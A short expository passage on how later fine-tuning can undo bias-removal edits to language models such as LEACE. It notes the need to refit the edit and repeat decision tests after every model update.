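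Whichever method a developer chooses, later training can undo it. *SteeringSafety* (2025) cites 2024 research in which fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety made models less fair. Keeping the edit in place during training might not help either. Belrose and colleagues warn that the model could learn to encode the protected attribute in a nonlinear form that LEACE doesn't remove. A developer would need to refit the edit and repeat the tests on decisions after every model update.
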